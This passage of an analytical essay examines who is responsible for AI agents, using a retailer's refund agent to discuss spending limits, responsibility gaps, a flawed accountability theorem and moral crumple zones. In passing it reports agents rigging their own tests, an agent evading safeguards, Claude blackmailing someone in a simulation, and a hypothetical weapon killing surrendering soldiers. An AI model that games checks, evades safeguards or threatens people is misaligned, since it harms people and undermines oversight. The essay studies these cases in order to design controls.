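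The head of customer service might keep the £300 limit for scanned goods, in case expensive items attract more fraud, and set a £30 limit for the rest. The £240 coffee machine would then have gone to a reviewer, who could have looked for the scan. If about half of the 200 unscanned refunds exceed £30, reviewing them would take five hours a day, compared with 200 hours for all 4,000 refunds.

A limit on single payments does not cap the total loss. Under the old rule, 4,000 payments of £300 could have cost the retailer £1.2 million in a day, and there was no limit on the number of payments. The retailer therefore needs limits on daily totals as well. A hundred unscanned refunds of up to £30 each come to at most £3,000. Scanned refunds average £40 each and total about £152,000 a day, so a daily cap of £200,000 leaves room for busy days.

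| Action | Can the retailer undo it? | Limit outside the model | When a person must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a parcel | No, but it discloses little | This customer's orders only | Never |
| Refund with a warehouse scan | Partly, and it has the goods | £200,000 a day | Above £300 an order |
| Refund without a scan | Only if the customer cooperates | £3,000 a day | Above £30 an order |
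| Refuse a refund | Yes, if someone notices | Alarm if refusals double | When the customer disputes it |
| Email a customer | No | Address on the order only | For any offer outside the standard wording |
| Change bank details | Rarely in time | Blocked | Staff do this themselves |

The maximum loss is the daily cap multiplied by the number of days before somebody stops the agent. If staff compare unscanned refunds with the stock every evening, the agent can lose at most £3,000 on them. If nobody checks from Friday morning until Monday morning, it can lose £9,000. The cap for scanned goods is much higher, but the retailer at least has those goods.

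Small details can defeat these limits. The £30 limit has to apply to the whole order, because otherwise the agent could refund the price of a coffee machine in eight payments of £30. The daily limit should cover any 24-hour period, or the agent could pay out £3,000 just before midnight and another £3,000 just after. The limits also cover only money that goes through the payment program, so if the agent can send replacement goods, the retailer needs a limit on those too.

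### Fixed checks around unpredictable agents

Software architects have reached much the same conclusion from experience with other unpredictable systems. According to Mezzalira, Ford and Newman recommend "deterministic guardrails around nondeterministic agents" to deal with agents that rig their own tests. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. Teams often respond to a failure by adding another warning to the files an agent reads, but Newman cited evidence that the agent's output gets worse as those files grow.

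Ford prefers fitness functions, which he and Rebecca Parsons have promoted since 2017. A fitness function automatically checks that a system still has some required property. For example, it might test whether a service still works at 20,000 requests a second. The retailer could use one to test every night that the payment program rejects an unscanned refund of £31.

Ford also warns that well-designed parts can fail in combination. At the retailer, the refund agent might pay £240 for a coffee machine while another program, responding to the same complaint, sends a replacement. Both have stayed within their limits, but the retailer has lost £480. Companies that built systems from many small services in the 2000s found that such problems were concentrated in the connections between services, which, according to Mezzalira, nobody owned or tested. Somebody therefore needs to set a boundary around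 the order as a whole, as well as one around each agent.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue for a stricter rule in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They would have developers stop below the highest of five levels of autonomy and keep some human control. At the lowest level, a model's output has no influence on what the program does next. At the levels in between, the model takes over more of the decisions about which functions to run and when, but developers still decide which functions exist. At the highest level, the model writes and runs new code, so developers can no longer list what the agent might do, and it could create a way around their safeguards.

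Their definition leaves unclear whether they oppose ordinary coding agents, an important case because these agents are already common. Osmani cites a 2026 survey by the software company Sonar in which 42% of committed code was AI-generated or had significant AI assistance. In the text, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints", but their scale puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top, which would include ordinary coding agents. The definition in the text would allow a coding agent that works in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose limits it cannot change. That position is much easier to defend, and amounts to saying that nobody should build an agent that can rewrite its own limits.

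The paper's evidence also better supports the milder position. Mitchell and colleagues reviewed product descriptions, surveys and research, and considered how greater autonomy would affect 14 values such as privacy and safety. Their analysis shows how the risks could grow, but it doesn't measure how often the harms occur. They also cite a 1980 incident in which American computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. The incident is a strong reason to require human approval for irreversible acts, but it is less relevant to whether an agent should write code in a sandbox.

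### Goals too open for a list

Kolt discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Nobody could list in advance everything the agent might try. It could import kettles, undercut a rival or hire a designer, and each plan raises its own legal and ethical questions. If fixing accountability before deployment requires a complete list of possible actions, it fails for the tasks on which agents are most useful.

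People can set the boundary before deployment partly because it covers actions, and there are far fewer kinds of action than plans. An agent cannot spend more than $100,000 from an account that holds $100,000 and has no overdraft, whatever its plan.

This works for money but much less well for language. An email tool is a single entry on the list, yet an agent can use it to apologise, sign a contract or blackmail someone. In the simulation where Claude threatened to disclose personal information, it needed only the ability to send a message. The retailer can restrict its agent to standard wording because refunds are repetitive, but an agent that negotiates with suppliers needs to write freely. No fixed program can reliably tell a firm offer from a threat.

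Baum and colleagues accept that nobody can write a complete list, because the same fact can count in favor of an action in one case and against it in another. They ask instead for a partial specification that people revise as they inspect what the agent has done. In the meantime, they want the agent to hand unfamiliar cases to a person. But revision comes too late for whoever is harmed by the first mistake, and the handover works only if the agent recognizes that a case is unfamiliar. The refund agent did not flag the status code "registered" as unfamiliar. A fixed program could have helped by stopping any payment that relied on a status code nobody had approved.

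### The price of tight limits

An agent that has to ask permission for everything saves no time. Mezzalira adds that agents are valuable because they are free to improvise, so restricting that freedom too much removes the reason for having them. Osmani's rule is to give agents "just enough autonomy", meaning no more than people can still check and stop.

The refund figures suggest that the conflict is often milder than this. Most of the agent's payments need no approval, and reviewers spend their five hours on the payments that contain half the errors. The approval threshold can also rise as the evidence improves. If the retailer persuaded the parcel company to report actual deliveries, and the error rate for unscanned refunds fell from 5% to 1%, the threshold would rise from £30 to £150.

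Other agents take actions that are irreversible, hard to check and urgent, and for these there may be no limit that is both safe and useful. Baum and colleagues say that a company should postpone deployment if the system is high-risk and nobody can oversee it properly. This does follow from the argument, but it is expensive for a company to postpone when its competitors do not.

### When somebody widens the limits

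Suppose complaints pile up in December and a new manager raises the limit for unscanned refunds from £30 to £300. The person who chose £30 is hardly responsible for what follows. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's idea of tracing handles this case fairly well. We hold a drunk driver responsible for a crash, even if he was too drunk to control the car, because he earlier chose to drink. If someone had secretly tampered with his brakes, we would trace the crash to that person instead. The new manager is like the driver, provided that he could see why the limit was £30. If the software firm removed the daily total in an update without telling the retailer, it would be like the person who tampered with the brakes.

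Tracing only works if changing a limit leaves a record, so neither the support worker nor the agent should be able to change one alone. It works best for large, deliberate changes. Five managers in turn might each raise the £30 limit by 20%, and each could defend their increase as small. The limit would then be about £75, a total increase of almost 150% that nobody had approved. To catch such gradual increases, the retailer has to compare every proposed limit with last month's limit, the original limit and the error rate that justified the original.

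## The view that no division of responsibility among individuals can be complete

Better records would catch a limit that drifts upward in small steps. But the fifth view holds that however carefully an organisation that uses AI agents names owners and sets limits, it will still cause some harms for which its members, even taken together, cannot fairly be held fully responsible. Philosophers have argued about this since 2004, and in 2026 two researchers published what they present as a mathematical proof.

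### Machines whose behavior nobody can predict

An operating manual normally helps settle who is responsible for a machine. It describes what the machine does in normal use, which gives the operator control and therefore responsibility. The same applies to a candle, although its manual is unwritten. If a lit candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that this way of assigning responsibility fails for learning machines, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can know what such a machine will do.

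One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost to his firm. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach a minimum, but it cannot predict what the lifts will do on a given afternoon, because the program has changed itself since the engineers installed it. The mistake is also not a defect in the usual sense, since a program that learns by trying things has to try some that fail. Matthias concluded that if responsibility requires knowledge and control, nobody is responsible for the missed meeting. Society can either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap".

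The retailer's refund agent fits this description only in part. It does not rewrite itself as the lifts do, because its model's weights stay the same while it works. But engineers cannot tell from a neural network's weights what it has learned, and have to infer it from tests. The agent's behavior also depends on whatever customers and tools send it. Matthias gave both as reasons why designers lose control, and both apply to the refund agent as much as to his lifts.

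Matthias's argument is weaker on prediction. The head of customer service can predict that about 20 of the day's 4,000 refunds will be wrong, though not which ones. Matthias dismisses this kind of foresight in a footnote because a statistic about lifts is no guarantee against an error. That is true, but responsibility rarely depends on guarantees. A haulage manager who sends out lorries with worn brakes is to blame when one crashes, even if she could not have predicted which one. Someone who knows the error rate can be held responsible for accepting it. If the rate was reasonable, however, nobody may be to blame for the particular error, and this more modest gap is much harder to dispute.

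### An aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied the argument to autonomous weapons. He imagined an aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

Sparrow considers who might be held responsible in the pilot's place. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose the wrong targets, and blaming them for an autonomous system's choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. A commanding officer is responsible when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place, because he accepts that risk when he orders the gun to fire. Sparrow thinks it becomes less fair to hold the officer responsible on the same grounds as weapons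 choose more of their own targets. Punishing the aircraft would achieve nothing, because it cannot suffer in a way that the victims' relatives would recognise as punishment.

Sparrow compares the aircraft to a child soldier, who has enough autonomy to escape his commander's control but not enough understanding to be blamed. Since Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, he concludes that using such weapons is unethical. Using them wrongs either the victims, because nobody is responsible for their deaths, or the officer who takes the blame for a decision he did not control.

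The comparison with child soldiers weakens Sparrow's argument, though. If an officer sends children into battle, most people would blame him more severely because he cannot control what they do. By the same reasoning, a commander who knows that a weapon may choose its own victims takes on more responsibility by launching it. Sparrow's case is stronger where the officer had good evidence that the weapon was safe, which is the same modest gap in responsibility that remained of Matthias's argument.

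### Four things that can go missing

Matthias and Sparrow were mainly concerned with blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that AI can also weaken three other forms of responsibility, and that a remedy for one form may not help with the others.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who can fairly take the blame | Everyone took reasonable care, and the agent still paid the wrong customer |
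| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the reasons for an act | The head of customer service cannot say why the agent read "registered" as "confirmed" |
| Public accountability | An explanation that a public body owes to citizens | A welfare office's contractor will not disclose why its software stopped a payment |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to carry it out | An engineer thinks wrong refunds are the finance department's concern |

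Some of these gaps have little to do with learning machines. When a government replaces case officers with software, much of the officers' discretion passes to programmers and data analysts, whose work the public rarely sees. Trade secrecy can then hide a program that its engineers understand. The gap in active responsibility can come from ignorance or pressure. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of soldiers who know the laws of war but lack the training and confidence to resist superiors who want them to use a new weapon unlawfully.

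Their distinctions help with the coffee machine case. The refund left a gap in moral accountability, even if it left none in culpability, and punishing the head of customer service would not close that gap.

Mao and colleagues turned the four gaps into a method for writing requirements for human oversight. Experts scored the resulting requirements higher on average than requirements from an existing method on six of seven quality measures. But most of the people who tried the method were students, and nobody has yet tested it on a real industrial project.

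### Whether a gap in blame matters

An agent's autonomy cannot excuse everyone connected with it. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, describes an engineer who builds a self-driving vehicle and sends it out without checking what could go wrong. The vehicle injures bystanders, and she is plainly to blame even though she could not control or predict it once it was out. Königs infers that a responsibility gap can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious, and he challenges people who worry about gaps to say which cases are left.

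This also answers a common fear about incentives. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that designers and operators who can escape blame have less reason to prevent harm. But designers and operators keep that reason if they can still be blamed for carelessness. Königs adds that someone may owe compensation without deserving blame. He responds to Sparrow's concern about respect for the enemy by arguing that an army can show respect in other ways, such as building monuments, and that saving even one life matters more than sending a message.

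Königs is persuasive about lone engineers. He makes his engineer responsible for the whole vehicle to set aside the problem of many hands, but the retailer cannot set it aside, because the duty to be careful is divided among several companies and nobody has settled how much care is enough. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raised this difficulty against an earlier reply by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who pointed out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and that society accepts this if the engineers took all reasonable precautions. But engineers know roughly what precautions a bridge requires.

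Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that a responsibility gap that nobody needs to care about makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. This disagreement is mostly verbal. Königs counts any blameless harm that results from a system's autonomy as a gap, and he says he would deny that gaps exist if the definition also required that someone ought to be responsible. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, do deny that gaps exist. They hold that a harm is either blameless or the indirect fault of designers, manufacturers or regulators, and that what matters is whether people have built the machine to an acceptable level of risk. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept defective and proposes splitting it into gaps in knowledge and misalignments of control.

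Under all these definitions, a careful company can harm a customer without anyone deserving blame. The customer will still want her money back and an explanation, and somebody has to provide them.

### Taking responsibility without being to blame

People sometimes accept responsibility for things they did not do. Champagne and Tonkens propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. Kiener (2022) asks more generally whether people can close a responsibility gap at will in this way.

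People who volunteer to take responsibility can close part of the gap. For example, the chief executive of a retailer whose AI agent issues refunds could promise to explain every wrong refund and repay anyone who loses money, and customers could hold her to that promise. But declaring herself guilty would not make her guilty, just as a false confession does not make an innocent person guilty. Accepting the blame could also end the search for people who had made real mistakes.

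Two other philosophers look for grounds that do not depend on a volunteer. Trystan Goetze (2022) bases vicarious responsibility, which means answering for what another did, on what he calls "moral entanglement". A mother takes on this kind of responsibility when she apologises for the window her son broke, even though she could not have stopped him. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), denies that there is a gap and favours a forward-looking, corrective responsibility for what people should now put right. Both ideas suit the refund agent quite well, because the software firm that built it is in the best position to correct it, whether or not the firm was at fault.

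In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) describe these as constructive approaches but want to replace argument with proof. Their theorem is meant to show that in some systems the shares of responsibility for a past event cannot add up to the whole.

### A theorem about feedback loops

Suppose the retailer adds an advisory agent that reads customers' satisfaction scores and recommends changes to the refund rules. The head of customer service adopts most of its recommendations, the refund agent works under the new rules, and the scores change again. After a month, refunds for goods that were never returned have doubled. The refund agent followed the rules, the advisory agent raised satisfaction, and the head of customer service approved a series of small changes.

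The theorem concerns loops like this one, in which at least one person and one AI agent influence each other, directly or through others. Tibebu and Shemtaga set four conditions for dividing responsibility fairly:

- **Attributability:** a party gets a share only if its action affected the outcome.
- **Foreseeability:** a party's share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome, given its own action and what it knew at the time.
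- **Non-vacuity:** at least one party's share reaches a set minimum, so that responsibility is not spread until it means nothing.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

Tibebu and Shemtaga then measure how independent each AI agent is. Its executive autonomy is the probability that it takes an action its supervisor would be very unlikely to choose. Its epistemic autonomy is the fraction of the uncertainty about its beliefs that remains once the supervisor's beliefs are known. Its compound autonomy is the product of the two. They also define measures of how far an agent's goals differ from its supervisor's and how often it contacts other agents unprompted, but the result uses neither.

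Let Λ be the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in a loop of *n* members. The proof has three steps:

1. Some outcomes depend only on the loop's members, so by Attributability nobody else can have a share.
2. According to a preliminary result, Lemma 1, no member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. By Foreseeability, no share can exceed that figure either.
3. The shares therefore total at most *n*(1 − Λ). Completeness requires a total of 1, which is possible only if Λ is no higher than 1 − 1/*n*.

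Tibebu and Shemtaga call this threshold the Accountability Horizon. The retailer's loop has three members, so its threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.667. Suppose the less independent of its two agents has an executive autonomy of 0.9 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.85. Then Λ is 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, which is above the threshold. Each member's share can be at most 0.235 and the three shares total at most 0.705, so at least 0.295 of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

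With the same agents, the result depends heavily on the size of the loop:

| Members of the loop | Threshold | Most that the members can bear together | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.470 | 0.530 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.705 | 0.295 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.940 | 0.060 |
| 5 | 0.800 | All of it | None |

These agents are extremely independent. An executive autonomy of 0.9 means that nine times out of ten, the agent does something its supervisor would hardly have considered. A retailer would not keep a refund agent that did this, though an agent that invents business plans might come closer to that level. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's own hypothetical cases, a hospital's loop has a Λ of only 0.175, and a group of trading agents reaches 0.621, just under its threshold of 0.667. Raising the trading agents' autonomy until Λ is 0.700 makes a tenth of the responsibility unassignable.

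Some of the responsibility also goes to software. In the retailer's loop, the head of customer service can bear at most 0.235, while the two agents can together bear up to 0.47, although neither agent can pay or be punished. Even below the threshold, the division may not satisfy anyone who wants a person to be held accountable. If Λ fell to 0.5, responsibility would count as fully assigned under the theorem, but the only person in the loop could bear at most half of it.

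### Why the proof does not work

The weak point is Lemma 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that a member's knowledge can remove only a limited part of the uncertainty about the outcome, and infer that the member cannot give the outcome a high probability. That doesn't follow, because an outcome can be very likely without anybody having special information about it.

The refund agent gets 0.5% of its 4,000 daily refunds wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of a day without one is 0.995⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. The head of customer service can be practically certain that the agent will make a wrong refund tomorrow, even if he has no idea what it is thinking. Yet Lemma 1 would cap his foresight at 0.235. In a related proof in the appendix, Tibebu and Shemtaga start from the outcome's base rate, which is how often it happens anyway, and add a term for information, but their final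 bound leaves out the base rate.

A simpler case shows that the lemma cannot be right in general. Suppose a refund can only be correct or wrong, and only the loop's members affect which it is. Lemma 1 then applies to both outcomes. With Λ at 0.765, the manager could give each outcome a probability of at most 0.235. The two probabilities would total at most 0.47, but they must total 1.

One could repair the lemma by restoring the base rate. The threshold would then depend on how common the outcome was, as well as on autonomy and the size of the loop. The impossibility might disappear for common outcomes. It would remain for rare ones, but much of it would come from their rarity, and rare accidents also happen without AI.

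The Foreseeability condition itself has a problem, because it can leave responsibility unassigned even when no AI agent is involved. If a driver looks at his phone for two seconds and kills a pedestrian, and the chance of a death from one such glance is 1 in 100,000, the condition caps his share of responsibility at 0.00001 and leaves almost all of it unassigned. People blame him because he took an obvious and needless risk, not because a death was likely. Strict liability does not depend on this kind of foresight at all. Tibebu and Shemtaga appeal to a theory of tort law in which liability depends on how probable it is that the defendant caused the harm. But that probability is judged after the event, and it can be close to 1 even when the harm was very unlikely beforehand.

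Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that fair divisions always exist below the threshold has the same problem. It assumes that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1. They take this assumption from a legal test of causation and do not derive it from their model, and it would often be false for a rare accident.

### The designer outside the loop

The proof uses the attributability condition to exclude the people whom a proponent of the design-time view would question first, even though this condition seems the least controversial. The proof considers only outcomes that nobody outside the loop can affect, and it treats the rules by which the loop's members respond to each other as fixed. At the retailer, those rules came from an engineer, who connected the advisory agent to the satisfaction scores, and from another company, which trained the model. Both would get a zero share of responsibility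 because the analysis begins after they have finished their work.

Outsiders can also affect a loop while it runs. The parcel-tracking company's message enters the retailer's loop from outside, and a clearer status would have prevented the coffee-machine refund, so the proof does not cover that refund. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that every loop of people and agents has at least one outcome that the proof does cover, because an outsider's action does not change the members' rules. But an outsider's action can still change what the members receive, and therefore what they do.

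The effect of a loop's size is also hard to accept. A bigger loop raises the threshold because each new member brings another capped share. The retailer could eliminate its unassigned 0.295 by passing the advisory agent's report through two more employees who each made small changes. The problem of many hands suggests that adding people makes responsibility harder to assign. Non-vacuity offers some protection, since no loop with these agents would pass with a minimum share of 0.3, whatever its size. But Tibebu and Shemtaga let whoever applies the theorem choose the minimum. They also write at one point that smaller loops put fewer systems over the threshold, which their figures contradict, since the threshold is 0.5 for two members and 0.9 for ten.

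The researchers acknowledge that their simulations check the model's internal consistency, not whether it describes real deployments. They generated 3,000 random systems and found unassigned responsibility in every system above the threshold and in none below it. But they calculated the unassigned share with the formula from the theorem, so this result was almost guaranteed. Nobody has yet measured these forms of autonomy in a working organisation.

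### Whether shares have to add up to one

Responsibility can be divided completely only if there is a fixed total to share out. Compensation has one, since the retailer lost £240 and any part that one party doesn't pay must fall on somebody else. But blame has no fixed total, so one person's blame doesn't necessarily shrink when another person is also at fault. If two people each deliberately leave one of two safety gates open, and the accident required both to be open, neither person's blame is half what it would have been if a careless stranger had left the other gate open.

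*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a system for auditing accidents that involve groups of agents and robots, uses a measure without this restriction. A party gets a degree of 1 if removing its contribution alone would have prevented the harm, and a half if a second contribution would also have had to be removed. Suppose a reviewer would have stopped the coffee-machine refund. Then removing either the agent's misreading or the rule that let the payment through unreviewed would have prevented the loss, so each gets 1, and the total is 2. Du and Chen relate their measure to the same legal test of causation that Tibebu and Shemtaga cite in support of Completeness. They also distinguish causal involvement from culpability, which requires that a party breached a duty.

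Completeness also assumes that there is always blame to divide, which Königs questioned. He would say that there is none if nobody was careless. The condition requires the parties to divide blame even then, so a pure accident counts as a failure of governance. Tibebu and Shemtaga consider a weaker version in which the shares need only reach a lower total. If the retailer accepted a total of 0.7, its threshold would rise from 0.667 to about 0.767, and the loop in the worked case would just pass.

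### Answering as a group, or breaking the loop

The fifth view does not depend on the theorem, because its best support is Thompson's more ordinary observation that a harm can exceed the sum of everyone's individual faults. Somebody has to deal with the remainder, and an organisation can do so. Tibebu and Shemtaga point out that their impossibility result no longer holds if a group can be responsible simply because it caused the outcome as a whole, as in some African and Confucian traditions of ethics. They suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions, but leave the details to a later paper.

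The retailer can already repay a customer, explain what it knows and change the system without first deciding which employee was at fault. But it should take responsibility only for what remains after individuals have accounted for their own choices, so that it does not treat the manager who ignored a warning the same as the colleague who gave it.

It can also change the system so that less responsibility is left unassigned. Tibebu and Shemtaga's impossibility applies only to systems that contain a loop of people and AI agents. In another of their hypothetical cases, officials review everything that four AI systems produce, and the systems receive no feedback during the same decision. This arrangement has no loop, so the theorem doesn't rule out a complete division of responsibility, however autonomous the systems are. Even if the theorem is right, people can avoid the impossibility by designing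 the system differently.

Greater transparency would help too, although Tibebu and Shemtaga say it cannot resolve the impossibility at a fixed level of autonomy. In their model, transparency lowers epistemic autonomy. If better explanations reduced it from 0.85 to 0.74 in the retailer's loop, Λ would fall to 0.666, just below the threshold.

The retailer could slow its loop by keeping the refund rules fixed for a month at a time. The advisory agent would still make recommendations, but the head of customer service would consider them together and test them on old cases before changing the rules. Next month's rules would still depend on this month's results, but removing all feedback would be a mistake. When a manager reads a sample of refunds and corrects the agent's instructions, he and the agent form a loop of two. Without that loop, he could see the agent's mistakes but not stop it from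 repeating them.

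## Whether the named person controls the agent or only takes the blame

Critics of named ownership worry most about a manager who can see an agent's mistakes but cannot stop them. Supporters of the responsibility matrix expect the accountable person to ask hard questions before deployment and watch the agent afterwards, because his own job is at stake. The critics reply that he can do this only if he has the authority to change what the agent does, enough information to know when it needs changing, and time to monitor it. Otherwise, they argue, naming him gives the company someone to blame without changing the agent. Both kinds of owner exist, and the dispute is mostly about which kind companies create when they name someone.

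### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the nearest human operator in an automated system can take the blame for a failure, even if they had little control over it, and so protect the technology's reputation. She named this danger after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside.

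One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light on the control panel went out because the control system had sent the valve a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Another instrument made it appear that the system held too much water, so the operators cut the flow of emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted.

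The operators were easy to blame because they made the accident much worse, but a presidential commission also criticised their training, procedures and control room design. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, and nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators. The light had the same flaw as the parcel company's "return registered" message, since people could mistake a step toward a result for the result itself.

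So a person in a moral crumple zone may be partly at fault. Elish objects that blame falls on that person and misses others who had more power to prevent the failure. At the retailer, the support worker who asked for an empty queue is at greater risk of this than the head of customer service, who controlled one cause of the coffee-machine refund, the £300 limit, but not how the model read "registered".

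### Answering for somebody else's decision

In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers about AI systems they had used regularly for at least three months. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. The management group included two crew members at a restaurant or café chain and a recruiting director. The systems read medical scans, decided loan applications or drew up schedules, so most did narrower work than an agent that chooses its own steps. Lee and colleagues found that the systems played three roles.

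| Role of the AI | Field | Who decides | What the worker has to justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Healthcare | The clinician | The clinician's own decision |
| Arbiter | Finance | The system | The system's decision, to the customer |
| Manager | Management | The system, by default | Any departure from its output |

The gap between accountability and authority was widest for the bank workers. One loan officer described two friends in very similar situations who applied for loans. The system approved one and refused the other, and he could only tell the second that he was sorry and didn't know why. Two branch managers had seen applicants whose bankruptcies followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. They thought the system had missed this context, but they had few ways to add it.

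The managers' position is less obvious. The recruiting director had formal authority to reject the system's recommendation, but he had a good reason not to, because he would then have to explain himself to his team. Nobody who followed the recommendation had to explain anything.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that each role in their sample corresponds mainly to one field, so they cannot tell whether the bank workers' frustration comes from the arbiter role or from banking. They also interviewed only workers, not the people who bought or designed the systems. The interviews are good evidence that companies sometimes separate accountability from authority, but not of how often they do. Having to explain a refusal to an angry customer is also a lighter burden than losing a job over it, and losing a job is closer to what Elish had in mind.

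### What people do when they cannot overrule the system

In *'Let Me Explain'*, Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025) followed three companies where predictive AI had taken over decisions from experts, who still had to present the results. Their longest study ran from 2019 to 2025 at a German bank with about 135,000 employees, where management had handed loan decisions to an AI tool in 2017. Loan consultants typed in the customer's details and clicked "make a decision", and after a refusal the tool produced one page of reasons. One consultant could not understand why an applicant with an above-average income and no debts had been refused for an "unstable financial situation".

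Many consultants hid the page from customers and made up reasons. Some blamed inflation for a new income threshold. Another insisted that a puzzled customer must have a bad entry in his credit history that he didn't know about. *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (Harvard Business Review, 2026), by the same researchers, adds that several customers noticed the consultants' uncertainty and that some moved to a competitor.

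This causes a different harm from the moral crumple zone. The consultant protects himself by giving a false explanation, so a customer who might have corrected a real mistake never finds out what it was. A named person who has to explain decisions without knowing the reasons for them may therefore leave the customer worse informed than if the bank had named nobody.

At the second company, which develops plant varieties, machines took over seed sorting. The human sorters could not overrule them either, because a machine separated the seeds as soon as it evaluated them. At first the sorters also bluffed, often telling supply chain managers that the colour was wrong. But the managers needed to know which country each batch would suit and kept complaining. The sorters studied the machines' images, learned to connect patterns in them with how the seeds would grow, and began weekly meetings with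 the managers, who came to rely on their advice.

The bank's consultants rarely saw the same borrower twice, so they had little chance to learn in this way. The comparison suggests that evidence and persistent questions can restore some influence to people who have lost their veto. It also complicates the case for giving the veto back, since one seed sorter said he sometimes disagreed with the machine and then heard from buyers that the seed was good.

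Recruiters at the third company, a consumer goods firm, welcomed their tool. Senior managers had long questioned their choice of candidates, so the recruiters presented the AI's scores as objective facts and kept their own opinions out of it. They later helped redesign the reports and chose the benchmarks that managers would compare candidates against, but still let the results appear to come from the software alone. The person closest to the system can therefore shift responsibility onto it as well as take the blame for it.

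These cases involve one decision at a time, while an agent's work may pass through several models and tools before anybody sees the result. SmarterArticles describes a framework in the journal *Digital Society* that calls the effect a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility drains away from step to step. Blame has no fixed total, so the image is misleading if it suggests one, but control does shrink along the way. Someone who approves a payment at the end of such a chain can accept or reject it, but can no longer ask for a better plan. The framework is conceptual, so it doesn't measure the size of the effect.

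### Reviewers who can refuse but don't

Even a reviewer with a working veto may not use it well. In an experiment described by Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 managers received the same document, attributed either to a human employee, to an AI tool, or to a named AI "employee". BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was presented as an employee. The share of accountability they accepted for errors fell by 9 percentage points, and the share they gave the AI rose by 8. They were also more likely to ask a colleague to check the work.

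If the retailer's reviewers normally caught half of the agent's errors, an effect of that size would mean they caught about 41%. Giving the agent a human-sounding job title is therefore a poor idea, and the result is evidence against the advice to treat agents as workers. But the experiment tested a label and did not vary whether the managers had any power over the system.

The blame that reviewers expect also affects what they approve. The Decision Lab's *Why do AI systems make responsibility feel like no one’s job?* observes that the safest strategy for an employee is often to follow the tool and point out afterwards that she did what it recommended. A small model shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose a reviewer thinks the agent is wrong about a refund with probability *q*. If she overrules it and it was right, she takes the full blame, set at 1. If she approves the refund and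 the agent was wrong, she takes a smaller share, *b*, because she followed the system.

Her expected blame is (1 − *q*) if she overrules the agent and *q* × *b* if she approves. To minimize her blame, she should overrule it only when *q* is greater than 1 / (1 + *b*). If *b* is 1, she overrules the agent whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. If *b* is 0.25, she overrules it only when she is more than 80% sure it is wrong, so she approves a refund that she thinks has a 70% chance of being wrong.

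Naming her as the accountable person raises *b*, which is what supporters of the matrix want. But a company can raise it too far. If approving a bad refund is four times as bad for her as blocking a good one, she will block any refund with more than a 20% chance of being wrong, and honest customers will wait for their money. If she has no power to refuse, the company can raise *b* as high as it likes without changing any payment, and she is then in a moral crumple zone.

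### Owners with more control than they admit

A named owner can also use an agent to get results he would be ashamed to ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a die. Participants saw ten rolls in private and received one US cent for each point reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, while reporting ten sixes would earn 60. In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves and others had a machine report them, using one of three methods.

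| How participants reported their rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| They told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| They chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, produced very similar figures. The percentages do not all measure quite the same act. Participants who set the dial never had to tell the machine to report a two as a six, and a setting slightly short of full accuracy is less plainly dishonest than a false rule. But the main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported rolls themselves. The sums at stake were tiny, and a manager who stood to gain a bonus might behave better or worse.

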